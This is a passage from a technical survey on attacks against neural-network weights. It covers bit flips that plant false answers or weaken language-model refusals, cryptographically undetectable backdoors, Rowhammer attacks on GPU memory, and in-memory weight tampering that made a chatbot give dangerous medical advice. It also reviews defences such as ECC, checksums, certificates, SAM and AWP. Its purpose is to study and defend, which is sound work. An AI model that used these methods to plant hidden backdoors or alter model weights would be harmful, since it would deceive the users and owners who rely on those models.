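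The number of flips needed depends heavily on the false answer chosen. Changing Qwen3-8B's answer from George Washington to William Henry Harrison, a real president, took one flip. Changing it to "Sakiko", a name with no connection to the question, took eight. For both questions together, plausible false answers took 4 flips and arbitrary ones took 32, after which the mathematics score was 60% instead of 81%. Guo and colleagues had chosen the plausible answers from words the model already ranked highly as alternatives to the right one. Such an answer can therefore be closer in weight space than an arbitrary one and take fewer flips to reach.

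Penalizing harm to other tasks can help an attacker plant false answers while keeping the model usable. When the attacker could alter any layer of the DeepSeek model, nine flips chosen with the penalty planted the false answers and left the mathematics score at 62%. Without the penalty, 50 flips ruined the model and failed to plant the false answers. The penalty is not always enough, however. In the same test on Llama, four flips chosen with the penalty planted the false answers but reduced the mathematics score to zero. Choosing the right option in an exam may need much less of the model than working through a calculation does, so the penalty can miss damage to abilities it does not measure.

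Other researchers have shown that a small number of flips can also weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Why there is room for a second behaviour

These attacks work because training data leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a model with two weights computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in all ordinary data. Training fixes $w_1$ but has no effect on $w_2$, because $w_2$ doesn't affect the loss. An attacker can set $w_2$ to 10 without changing the result of any test on ordinary data, and later send an input with $x_2 = 1$, which adds 10 to the score.

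Real networks seldom have an input that is always zero, but ordinary data barely constrain many combinations of their weights. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million weights. It gives each of the 50,000 training images ten scores, for a total of 500,000. Keeping all of these scores fixed puts at most 500,000 conditions on a very small change to the weights. To a first approximation, this leaves at least 10.5 million independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any training score. Most of those directions can still change the scores for images that contain the trigger.

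The count is only a guide, because the approximation is less accurate for larger weight changes and the network must also stay accurate on new images, not just those it trained on. A photo also looks much the same with or without a small patch in the corner, so most weight changes that affect the network's output for one version will affect it for the other. This may be partly why networks with Garg and colleagues' backdoors lost some accuracy when the weight changes were tightly limited.

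Li and colleagues replaced each of the last layer's weights in a ResNet-18 with a much larger number, one weight at a time. Many of the weights could take values up to about 30 with hardly any loss of accuracy, even though trained weights in such networks mostly lie between −1 and 1.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) turns the idea into a theorem about backdoors that attackers plant through training data. It defines a class of models' memorization capacity as, roughly, how many irrelevant sets of inputs a model can learn to treat specially while still classifying ordinary data correctly. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data only if this capacity is above zero, and such an attack exists if the capacity is above zero for inputs that carry a suitable trigger. The theorem explains why hijacked versions of a network exist, but because it concerns only what a class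 of models can represent, it doesn't explain why their weights are so close to the original network's.

The experiments fit the capacity explanation but don't prove it. At the tightest limit on how far the weights could move, Garg and colleagues' backdoor succeeded on 18% of images in the 20-layer network and 75% in the 56-layer one, which has more spare weights. But a deeper network also has more layers in which a small change can grow, which could also explain the difference.

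### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some networks an owner who suspects a hijack cannot detect it even by inspecting the weights instead of relying on accuracy tests, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if so, takes over the output. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. However, someone who examines the weights might recognize the signature checker.

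The other construction survives full inspection, but it applies to a narrower kind of network. This network has one hidden layer and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, so that for some secret vector $s$ every product $g_i \cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their weighted sum, and so flips the classification.

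An inspector could detect the backdoor only by noticing that the $g_i$ are not quite random. Goldwasser and colleagues show that noticing this is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much modern cryptography relies. A similar construction for ReLU networks depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

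These networks are far from the ones in everyday use because their hidden layer is never trained. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also work out the secret $s$. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the lattice-based construction gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well. They built a backdoor for deeper networks that does give an advantage and is undetectable even with unlimited computing power, but the first layer must still be random and fixed. This backdoor also has a different effect, letting the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the output.

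In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary image classifier, which makes their method closer to the attacks on trained networks. To some of the weights in its last layers, they add a sparse pattern that carries the backdoor and random noise that hides the pattern. They prove that distinguishing the result from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. If that problem is as hard as researchers believe, a chosen perturbation can be impossible to distinguish efficiently from a random one, even though only the chosen one carries a backdoor.

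The proof compares the hijacked network with a noisy copy of the original, so someone who has the original weights can still detect the attack by checking for differences. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points. A large drop is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because anyone who knows how accurate the noisy copy should be could use the drop to tell the two networks apart. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, though this is weaker evidence than a proof covering all efficient detectors.

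Two other papers extend this work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants similar backdoors by changing only the output weights of trained image classifiers, though the original proof does not carry over exactly because trained weights are not independent of each other. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic tool for scrambling programs, which is still far too slow for practical use.

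Access to the weights seems to matter for hiding a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker can act only through the labels of training examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker had can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. The defender only has to repeat the attacker's training. The result does not cover attackers who change the weights directly.

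Goldwasser and colleagues show that more training can leave an undetected backdoor fully intact. They prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes exactly the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

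Ordinary accuracy tests miss a hijack because they average over inputs that almost never contain the trigger. If one normal image in a million contained it, a test on 10,000 images would have about a 1% chance of including such an image, and one more mistake would hardly stand out. OneFlip lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.01 percentage points, or one extra error in the 10,000 test images. Harmful weight settings therefore lie close to good ones, whether we measure distance by the number of flipped bits or by the largest change to any single weight, and a good test score is no evidence that a network has avoided them. But in all these experiments, someone had to supply an attack loss or design the backdoor, which doesn't happen in ordinary training.

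## Can such changes be made in real memory, and what prevents them?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers worked out which bits to flip and then changed them in software. A real attacker has to cause those flips in a physical memory chip, and the chip's flaws largely determine which ones are possible. Researchers have still damaged networks this way, in ordinary computer memory and on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks. The newest attacks use bit flips to take control of the whole computer, which lets the attacker rewrite as many weights as they like.

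### Why an attacker cannot flip any bit at will

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes it many times a second. Accessing a row of cells makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. A Rowhammer attack accesses a row many times before the next refresh, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows even if the attacker's program has no permission to read or write them. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

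Only about 0.05% of memory cells are weak enough to flip, according to an earlier measurement that *ROBBIN* cites. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak and in which direction they flip, so two chips of the same model have different weak cells. In *ROBBIN*'s hammering tests of three 8-gigabyte memory modules from different manufacturers, 7.1% of the 4-kilobyte blocks in one module had at least one weak cell, compared with 36.7% in another and 60.9% in the third.

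An attacker can sometimes influence where the computer loads the weights, so that the bit they want to change lands on a weak cell. But hammering also flips other weak cells nearby, which the attacker may not want. This matters most for quantized networks, where an attacker usually needs several particular flips. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes an attack in ordinary computer memory designed to produce exactly the chosen flips.

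### Rowhammer reaches graphics processors

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips in a GPU's own memory. They found eight weak bits in four banks (sections of memory) of an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card. They placed a victim's network in memory so that one of these flips hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. A single flip cut the accuracy of each of five ImageNet classifiers to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

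The attack worked with so few weak bits because floating-point networks have many vulnerable weights. But moving the weights in blocks doesn't change where each weight begins within a block, so a weak cell has only a one in 16 chance of lining up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. An attacker with eight weak cells therefore needs some luck.

Later attacks found many more weak cells. The table gives the rates that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports for its own attack and earlier ones, all without error correction.

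| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

These rates are extrapolations. GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte is based on eight flips observed in four banks of an A6000, which together hold half a gigabyte. Lin and colleagues' figure of 23,500 times more flips compares different cards, and on the same card the increase is about 7,200-fold. Even that increase brings the flip rate of GPU memory close to that of ordinary DDR4 memory, where the strongest attack they cite reached 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

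Lin and colleagues found no bit flips in the cards they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in Nvidia's server GPUs, or GDDR6X, or in newer cards that use GDDR6. Researchers have so far demonstrated the attack on workstation cards, which some cloud companies also rent out, but not on the server hardware that runs the largest models.

Even at the highest rate in the table, an attacker would need to control where the model's weights sit in memory. Liu and Chen's random trials suggested that Llama-2-7B in 8-bit form has about three bits that can each ruin it. On the A5000, roughly one bit in 23,000 can flip. If an attacker hammered all the memory that held the model without choosing where the weights went, the chance of flipping one of those three bits would be about 1 in 8,000. Having more bits that can flip helps the attacker mainly by providing more places to put a chosen bit.

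### Backdoors on real chips

Unwanted flips are especially harmful to a backdoor attack, because the attacker needs the network to keep working on ordinary inputs. *ROBBIN* tested this with OneFlip, Li and colleagues' single-flip attack, which barely reduces accuracy when the bit is flipped in software. On the three memory modules, the attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16 image classifier from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, because hammering also flipped sign and exponent bits in other weights. The backdoor worked on 70% to 86% of the images that contained the trigger.

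In the ROBBIN attack, the attacker first maps the memory's weak cells and then designs the backdoor around them. For each block of weights, a search tries the most promising places in memory, applies every flip that hammering would cause there, and measures the effect on both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy. It keeps the best place that leaves accuracy above a set limit. The design therefore accounts for unwanted flips from the start, and some turn out to help.

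This restored the backdoor's success rate to about 90% on all three modules, with ordinary accuracy above 83%. The tests used ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, in both 8-bit and 32-bit form. The 8-bit attacks caused between 70 and 434 flips, far more than OneFlip's one. On an 8-bit ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the backdoor worked on 97.7% of images and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

The flips account for only part of these success rates. The trigger was a patch designed for the network, and it fooled the unmodified ResNet-20 on 62% of images in the network's 8-bit version and 49% in its 32-bit version. The accuracy loss is also large enough for a careful owner to notice. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need the exact bits that a software search would pick. Many different sets of flips can produce much the same backdoor, so at least one of them is likely to be possible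 on a memory chip with enough weak cells.

The altered weights exist only in the computer's working memory. If the owner reloads the network from disk to inspect it, they will see a clean copy.

### Taking over the computer instead

An attacker who controls the computer doesn't need to limit the number of bit flips. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that record which parts of a GPU's memory each program may use. A program with a corrupted entry can reach other programs' memory, and from there gain control of the host computer. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes two other attacks with the same aim.

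More weak cells make such a takeover much faster. Lin and colleagues estimate that, without error correction, it takes 21.9 hours on an A6000 with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. The attacker can then set the weights to any values, and so make the small changes to every weight that Garg and colleagues used for their backdoors. Rowhammer alone could hardly make these changes, which must be precise across millions of weights.

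An attacker can also get this kind of access without Rowhammer. In October 2026 the company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on an Nvidia platform that altered a model's weights after the computer had loaded them. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that the attack takes less than a minute, that users would not notice it and that it would also work on other companies' hardware.

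According to the company's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a sufficiently privileged component can change a model in memory after the usual verification has finished. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access prevents such changes. Nvidia had worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

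Eclypsium sells security products for servers and AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The demonstration is good evidence that someone with deep access can change a model's answers unnoticed. But it reveals little about how fragile the weights are, because that person can replace as many weights as needed.

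### Error correction

Nvidia's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory repair or detect a small number of flips. On the workstation cards, one byte of extra bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The extra bits are chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, and the number of flips then determines what the memory can do:

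- After one flip, the data are one step from the correct pattern and at least three from any other, so the memory restores the correct one.
- After two flips, another valid pattern may be just as close, so the memory can only report an error.
- After three flips, the data may be one step from a wrong pattern. The memory then "corrects" a fourth bit and carries on as if nothing had happened.

All the flips in the GPUHammer tests were single ones, so ECC would have repaired every one of them. GPUThor causes so many flips that two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 for about a day each. They got 94 errors that the memory detected but could not repair, and one silent corruption. (The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), describing the August version of the paper, gave 11 detected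 errors and one silent corruption for a single bank.)

ECC remains a strong defence against an attacker who wants to edit weights directly. Without ECC, Lin and colleagues found 57,247 flips in four banks of the same card, but with it they got only one silent error, whose location depended on the chip. An attacker would have great difficulty using such an error to build a backdoor or to hit one of the few bits that can ruin a quantized language model.

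ECC does much less to prevent sabotage or a takeover. Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, and Lin and colleagues could cause about one such error an hour. The card also took up to 10 milliseconds to stop a program after an error, which left the attackers time to use the corrupted data. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues gained control of the host computer after about four days of preparation.

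OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed on Nvidia's updated advice in August 2026. Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, and says this isolation can block or greatly limit the takeover. Lin and colleagues agree about the attack that uses detected errors, which works only with the isolation off. But their attack using the silent error succeeded even with it on.

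On the A6000, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. Stronger codes can repair more flips but need more space. Memory makers could also build chips that count how often each row is accessed and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. This would address the cause, but owners cannot add it to cards they already have. Not sharing a GPU with strangers removes one common route of attack, but it makes rented computing more expensive and does not help if the owner runs untrusted code.

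*ROBBIN* suggests another defence, mapping the weak cells and keeping the weights away from them. On ResNet-20 this restored ordinary accuracy to 91% and reduced the backdoor's success to what the trigger achieved alone. But it means giving up every block with a known weak cell, which would have been 7% of the blocks in the best module and 61% in the worst. Since the attack needed only 18 to 130 blocks, avoiding just the most vulnerable ones might keep much of the protection and lose less memory.

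### Checksums on the weights

A checksum is a short number computed from the weights. The owner computes it once from a clean copy and later recomputes it from the weights in memory. If the two numbers differ, something has changed, and the owner can reload the clean copy. This detects changes from any cause, including a hijack that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

How much a checksum guarantees depends on its type. The simplest is the sum of the stored integers. If an attacker flips the top bit of a 5, the weight becomes −123 and the sum falls by 128. If they also flip the top bit of a −20, that weight becomes 108 and the sum rises by 128, back to its original value, so the checksum misses both changes. A cryptographic hash rules this out because it is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different set of weights with the same hash.

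Frequent checks add a lot of work because each one has to read all the weights. For an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights, a GPU that reads 700 gigabytes a second needs at least 10 milliseconds per check, plus the time to compute the hash. A language model also reads its weights each time it generates a token, so checking before every token would at least double the reading unless the hardware combined the two reads. If checks are less frequent, an altered model can keep answering until the next one.

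The checksum must also cover the shared scale factors and the 32-bit biases, since a flip there can do more harm than one in an ordinary weight. The owner also has to keep the program and the reference value out of the attacker's reach, because someone who has taken over the host can otherwise replace the reference value or make the program report no change. A checksum computed only when the model is loaded can't detect an attack like Eclypsium's, which changes the model after loading.

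### Coarser weights and clipping

Quantization limits how far one flip can move a weight, which is a real gain over floating point. It might seem that using fewer bits would tighten the limit further, but it does not. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is $M$ and each weight has $b$ bits. One step is then worth $M/(2^{b-1}-1)$, and flipping the top bit moves the weight by $2^{b-1}$ steps:

$$\text{largest change} = \frac{2^{b-1}}{2^{b-1}-1}\, M$$

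The worst flip changes a weight by 1.01 times $M$ with 8 bits, 1.14 times $M$ with 4 bits and twice $M$ with 2 bits. Using fewer bits leaves fewer to attack but makes the worst flip larger. This helps to explain why Rakin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from storing weights in 4 or 6 bits.

One-bit weights can help for a different reason. Each is stored as either $+a$ or $-a$, so a flip changes it by $2a$, twice the size of the layer's other weights. In the earlier 8-bit example, the flip changed a weight by 0.64, more than six times the layer's typical weight of 0.1. Because each flip makes a smaller relative change to one-bit weights, an attacker should need more flips. However, one-bit networks are usually less accurate and generally need to be trained in this format from the start.

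Clipping reduces $M$ directly. If the owner limits a layer's weights to half their former range before quantizing them, the worst flip moves a weight half as far. But clipping also shrinks the largest weights, and a few of those can be essential, such as the "super weights" in language models. Clipping one of these could itself cause some of the damage an attacker wants. Alternatively, the owner can train the network against the worst perturbations to make it less sensitive to weight changes.

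Neither coarser weights nor clipping protects the numbers that remain in high precision. These take up little memory, so an owner could give them stronger error correction than the rest. An attacker could then no longer easily succeed by flipping random bits in them, and would have to search the 8-bit weights for damaging flips.

### Proofs that no small change can do harm

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against an attack that is better at finding which weights to change. A certificate is a proof that no weight change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer to a given input. Weng, Zhao and colleagues developed a method for producing such certificates in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), and also used it to guide quantization.

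The limit that Tsai and colleagues derived in 2021, which appeared earlier as a ceiling on how much an error can grow, also works as a certificate. Suppose the network gives label $i$ a score of $s_i$ and another label $j$ a lower score of $s_j$. If every weight in one hidden layer may change by up to $\epsilon$, label $j$ cannot overtake label $i$ as long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{s_i - s_j}{\|z\|_1 \cdot \prod_m R_m \cdot \|W_i - W_j\|_1}$$

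The denominator is the earlier upper bound on the change in the gap between the two scores, divided by $\epsilon$. It combines the size of the layer's inputs, the growth in each later hidden layer and the effect of the final weights. If the gap cannot change by as much as label $i$'s lead, the other label cannot overtake it. The owner has to repeat the calculation for every other label and every input of interest.

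As an invented example, suppose the layer has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, so that $\|z\|_1$ is 100. Suppose also that there is one later hidden layer with $R$ = 10, a final factor of 5 and a lead of 10. The certificate then covers changes of up to 10/(100 × 10 × 5) = 0.002 per weight. Each further layer with $R$ = 10 divides this limit by 10, so with ten such layers in total it is two trillionths.

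The certificate is even less useful for bit flips. By the same reasoning, changing one weight by 0.64 could change the gap by as much as 0.64 × 1 × 10 × 5 = 32, which is more than the lead of 10. The flip may well be harmless, but the certificate cannot show this because it is based on the worst possible arrangement of weights in every later layer.

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 verifier checks bit flips directly. For each weight, it works out the values that the permitted flips could produce, replaces the weight with a range containing them all, and calculates the possible range of every later signal. If the correct label scores highest throughout these ranges, no permitted flip in that weight can change the answer. Otherwise, the verifier turns the question into an integer optimization problem, and a solver either proves the weight safe or finds a harmful flip.

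Their toy network shows why the second step, an exact check, is needed. One flip can turn a weight stored as −1 in 4 bits into −2, −3, −5 or 7, so the range runs from −5 to 7. The second label can win within this range, but the range also includes values, such as 3, that no single flip can produce. The verifier therefore has to check the four possible values, and 7 does change the answer. The exact check makes the method complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict given enough time, but that time can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of flips.

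Certified networks are small, mostly fully connected classifiers with a few layers, for tasks such as reading handwritten digits. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons has about 111,000 weights, while Llama-2-7B has about 60,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for noisy copies extends to a model with 7 billion weights, but only for changes with a total length of about 0.01. Flipping the top bit of a single 8-bit weight usually changes it by much more than that.

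## What happens when training searches for the worst weight perturbation?

Even without a certificate, a trainer can make a network more tolerant of weight changes by searching for the most damaging small change during training and updating the weights so that it does less harm. Two research groups introduced such methods in 2020. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was designed to improve accuracy on new data, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) was designed to make image classifiers harder to fool with altered photos. Neither group set out to stop attacks on the weights, but their experiments show how easy it is to use gradients to find weight changes that sharply increase the loss, and the trade-offs of making the loss less sensitive to them.

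### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights, however steeply it rises nearby. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, instead lowered the loss at the worst point within a distance $r$:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\| \le r} L(w+v)$$

Sharpness is the inner maximum minus $L(w)$, so the inner maximum is low only if the loss and sharpness are both low.

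An exact search for the worst $v$ would be far too slow to repeat at every step. Over a short distance, though, the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so the trainer uses a change of length $r$ in that direction:

$$v = r\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

One update then has four steps:

1. The trainer computes the gradient at the current weights on a batch of examples.
2. They move the weights uphill along it, by a distance $r$.
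3. They compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. They go back to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step, using the second gradient.

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10a^2 + b^2)$, which is ten times as curved along $a$ as along $b$. At $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training would move both weights by the same amount. A step of length $r = 0.1$ uphill leads to about (0.17, 1.07), where the gradient is (1.71, 1.07). The SAM step therefore moves $a$ about 1.6 times as far as $b$. The uphill step increases the gradient most along $a$, where the loss is more curved, so SAM reduces $a$ faster than ordinary training would.

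In this example the curvature is the same everywhere, so no region is flatter than another. A real network has many weight settings with low loss, and the loss is much flatter around some than around others. For small $r$, the loss at the uphill point is about $L(w) + r\|\nabla L(w)\|$, so SAM adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. Close to a minimum, the gradient is longer where the curvature is higher, so the penalty favours flatter regions.

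Foret and colleagues found that SAM reduced the test error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. Each SAM update computes two gradients instead of one, so they also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data and compared SAM with the better of the two results. The benefit was much larger when they randomly changed the labels of 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A small ResNet then reached 77.9% accuracy on clean test images with SAM and 26.2% without it.

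They also measured the curvature of a WideResNet trained with and without SAM, leaving out batch normalization because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret. The largest curvature was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. At an exact minimum, a worst-case move of length 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.12 in the first network and 0.005 in the second. Both networks had the same design and learned the same task, so the task did not require such steep directions. They remained after ordinary training because its objective does not directly penalize them.

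SAM did not remove all the steep directions. The steepest still had 2.6 times the curvature of the fifth steepest, compared with up to 11.4 times in the ordinary network. SAM also flattens the loss only for small weight changes. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of 0.05 for $r$, the limit on the length of the combined change to all weights. The top-bit flip in the earlier 8-bit example changed a single weight by 0.64, so a network that is flat by SAM's standard could still be easy to break with bit flips.

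### Perturbing inputs and weights together

The standard defence against altered photos is adversarial training, which searches for the most misleading small change to each training photo and trains the network on the result. Robust accuracy is the share of photos a network still classifies correctly under attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang report that a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached a robust accuracy of 84% on its training photos but only 43% on new ones. With ordinary training and unaltered photos, the gap in accuracy between training photos and new ones is always below ten points.

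They suspected that sharpness was involved. When they moved the weights in random directions at various stages of training, the surrounding loss surface was quite flat up to about the 103rd pass through the data, when robust accuracy on new photos peaked. After that, the surface became sharper and the gap grew. Flatter surfaces also went with smaller gaps across different versions of adversarial training. But a small gap did not guarantee high robust accuracy on new photos. Stopping early gave the flattest surface but not the highest accuracy, because the network had not learned the training photos well enough.

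AWP flattens the surface directly. The trainer solves

$$\min_w \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i'} L\big(f(x_i'; w+v),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i'$ is an altered version of photo $i$ within a small limit, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $v$ may change each layer by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of that layer's length. In each update, the trainer alters the photos with ten gradient steps, moves the weights uphill with one more, and computes the gradient at the perturbed weights. As in SAM, they then undo the perturbation before applying the update.

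The limit is relative because a trainer can rescale layers without changing the network's function. If the trainer multiplied one layer's weights by ten and divided another's by ten, a perturbation of fixed size would be ten times weaker in the first layer and ten times stronger in the second.

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%. Its final robust accuracy improved much more, from 44.4% to 54.7%, because robust accuracy no longer fell sharply late in training. Wu and colleagues also added AWP to five kinds of adversarial training for larger networks and tested them with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Accuracy on unaltered photos changed only slightly, falling in two cases and rising in the other three.

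Perturbation limits between 0.1% and 0.5% of each layer's length gave clear gains for both training methods tested. At 2%, the surface was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell even on the training photos, so the extra flatness came at the expense of learning the task.

Random noise was a poor substitute for adversarially chosen weight changes. It had no obvious effect on a trained network's loss until its norm equaled that of the weights, whereas a chosen change of 0.5% of that norm raised the loss far more. Training with random noise of up to 30% barely improved robust accuracy, and noise of 60% or more reduced it. Random noise had to reach 100% to flatten the loss surface as much as AWP did with a budget of 0.5%.

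One gradient step found a weight perturbation harmful enough to train against. Taking five or ten steps instead made almost no difference to robust accuracy, though this doesn't prove that one step finds the worst perturbation.

### What explains the gain?

All four NeurIPS reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* complained that it had no theory to explain why AWP works. One also worried that a network might struggle to learn while the trainer kept perturbing its weights in the worst way. Two questioned the added computation, expecting the total to at least double, although Wu and colleagues measured an increase of about 8%. That figure is plausible because adversarial training already takes ten gradient calculations to alter the photos and an eleventh to update the weights, so a twelfth adds about 9%. SAM doubles the computation because ordinary training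 needs only one gradient calculation.

The published version of the paper gives a theoretical argument that only weakly explains AWP's success. The argument uses a known upper bound on a network's error on new data. This bound includes the average rise in loss when random noise changes the weights. The worst rise is never smaller than the average, so reducing the worst rise also limits the average. But if the average rise were what mattered, training with random noise should work at least as well, since it targets that average directly, and in the same paper it hardly worked at all.

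To find out which training examples mattered, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, sorted the altered photos by loss and chose the weight perturbation to raise the loss on only one group at a time. Targeting the low-loss photos was enough to stop the late deterioration, but targeting the high-loss photos did not stop it and made robust accuracy worse. This suggests that AWP helps mainly by keeping the network from memorizing photos on which its loss is already low.

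Their method, robust weight perturbation, therefore restricts when the weights are perturbed and for which photos. On CIFAR-10, it perturbs the weights only for photos with a loss below 1.7, which means the network gives the correct label a probability above 18%. Few photos qualify early in training, so the weights are perturbed little or not at all. Later, the trainer stops the uphill search once the loss on every photo in the batch has risen past 1.7, or after ten steps.

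The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of adversarial training, each used alone, with AWP, and with robust weight perturbation (RWP). PGD-20 is a standard attack with 20 gradient steps.

| Training and test | Alone | With AWP | With RWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unaltered photos | 86.5% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Standard, PGD-20 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 62.9% |
| Standard, AutoAttack | 52.2% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
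| TRADES, unaltered photos | 84.4% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| TRADES, PGD-20 | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 52.6% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| RST, unaltered photos | 89.9% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| RST, PGD-20 | 62.4% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| RST, AutoAttack | 59.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% |

The new method beat AWP in every row, but some of the gains are smaller than they look. With standard adversarial training, its lead shrinks from 4.3 points under PGD-20 to one point under the stronger AutoAttack. It also takes up to ten uphill steps in the weights, while AWP takes one.

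Yu and colleagues also found that when they increased AWP's budget for weight perturbations up to eightfold, the best robust accuracy fell well below its peak. They suggest that the network used capacity to withstand weight changes, leaving less for withstanding altered photos.

### Does flatness explain good generalization?

SAM rests on an old idea that flat solutions generalize better to new data. Foret and colleagues support this idea by proving that, with high probability, a network's loss on new data is at most its worst training loss within a distance $r$ of its current weights, plus a term that grows with the length of the weights relative to $r$. This bound gives a reason to prefer low sharpness, but it may be far above the actual loss, and two networks with very different bounds can perform equally well.

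Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had already used the same rescaling of layers in ReLU networks to show that one function can have almost any sharpness. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by $w_2$. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, and both give zero loss. But the largest curvature, here $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

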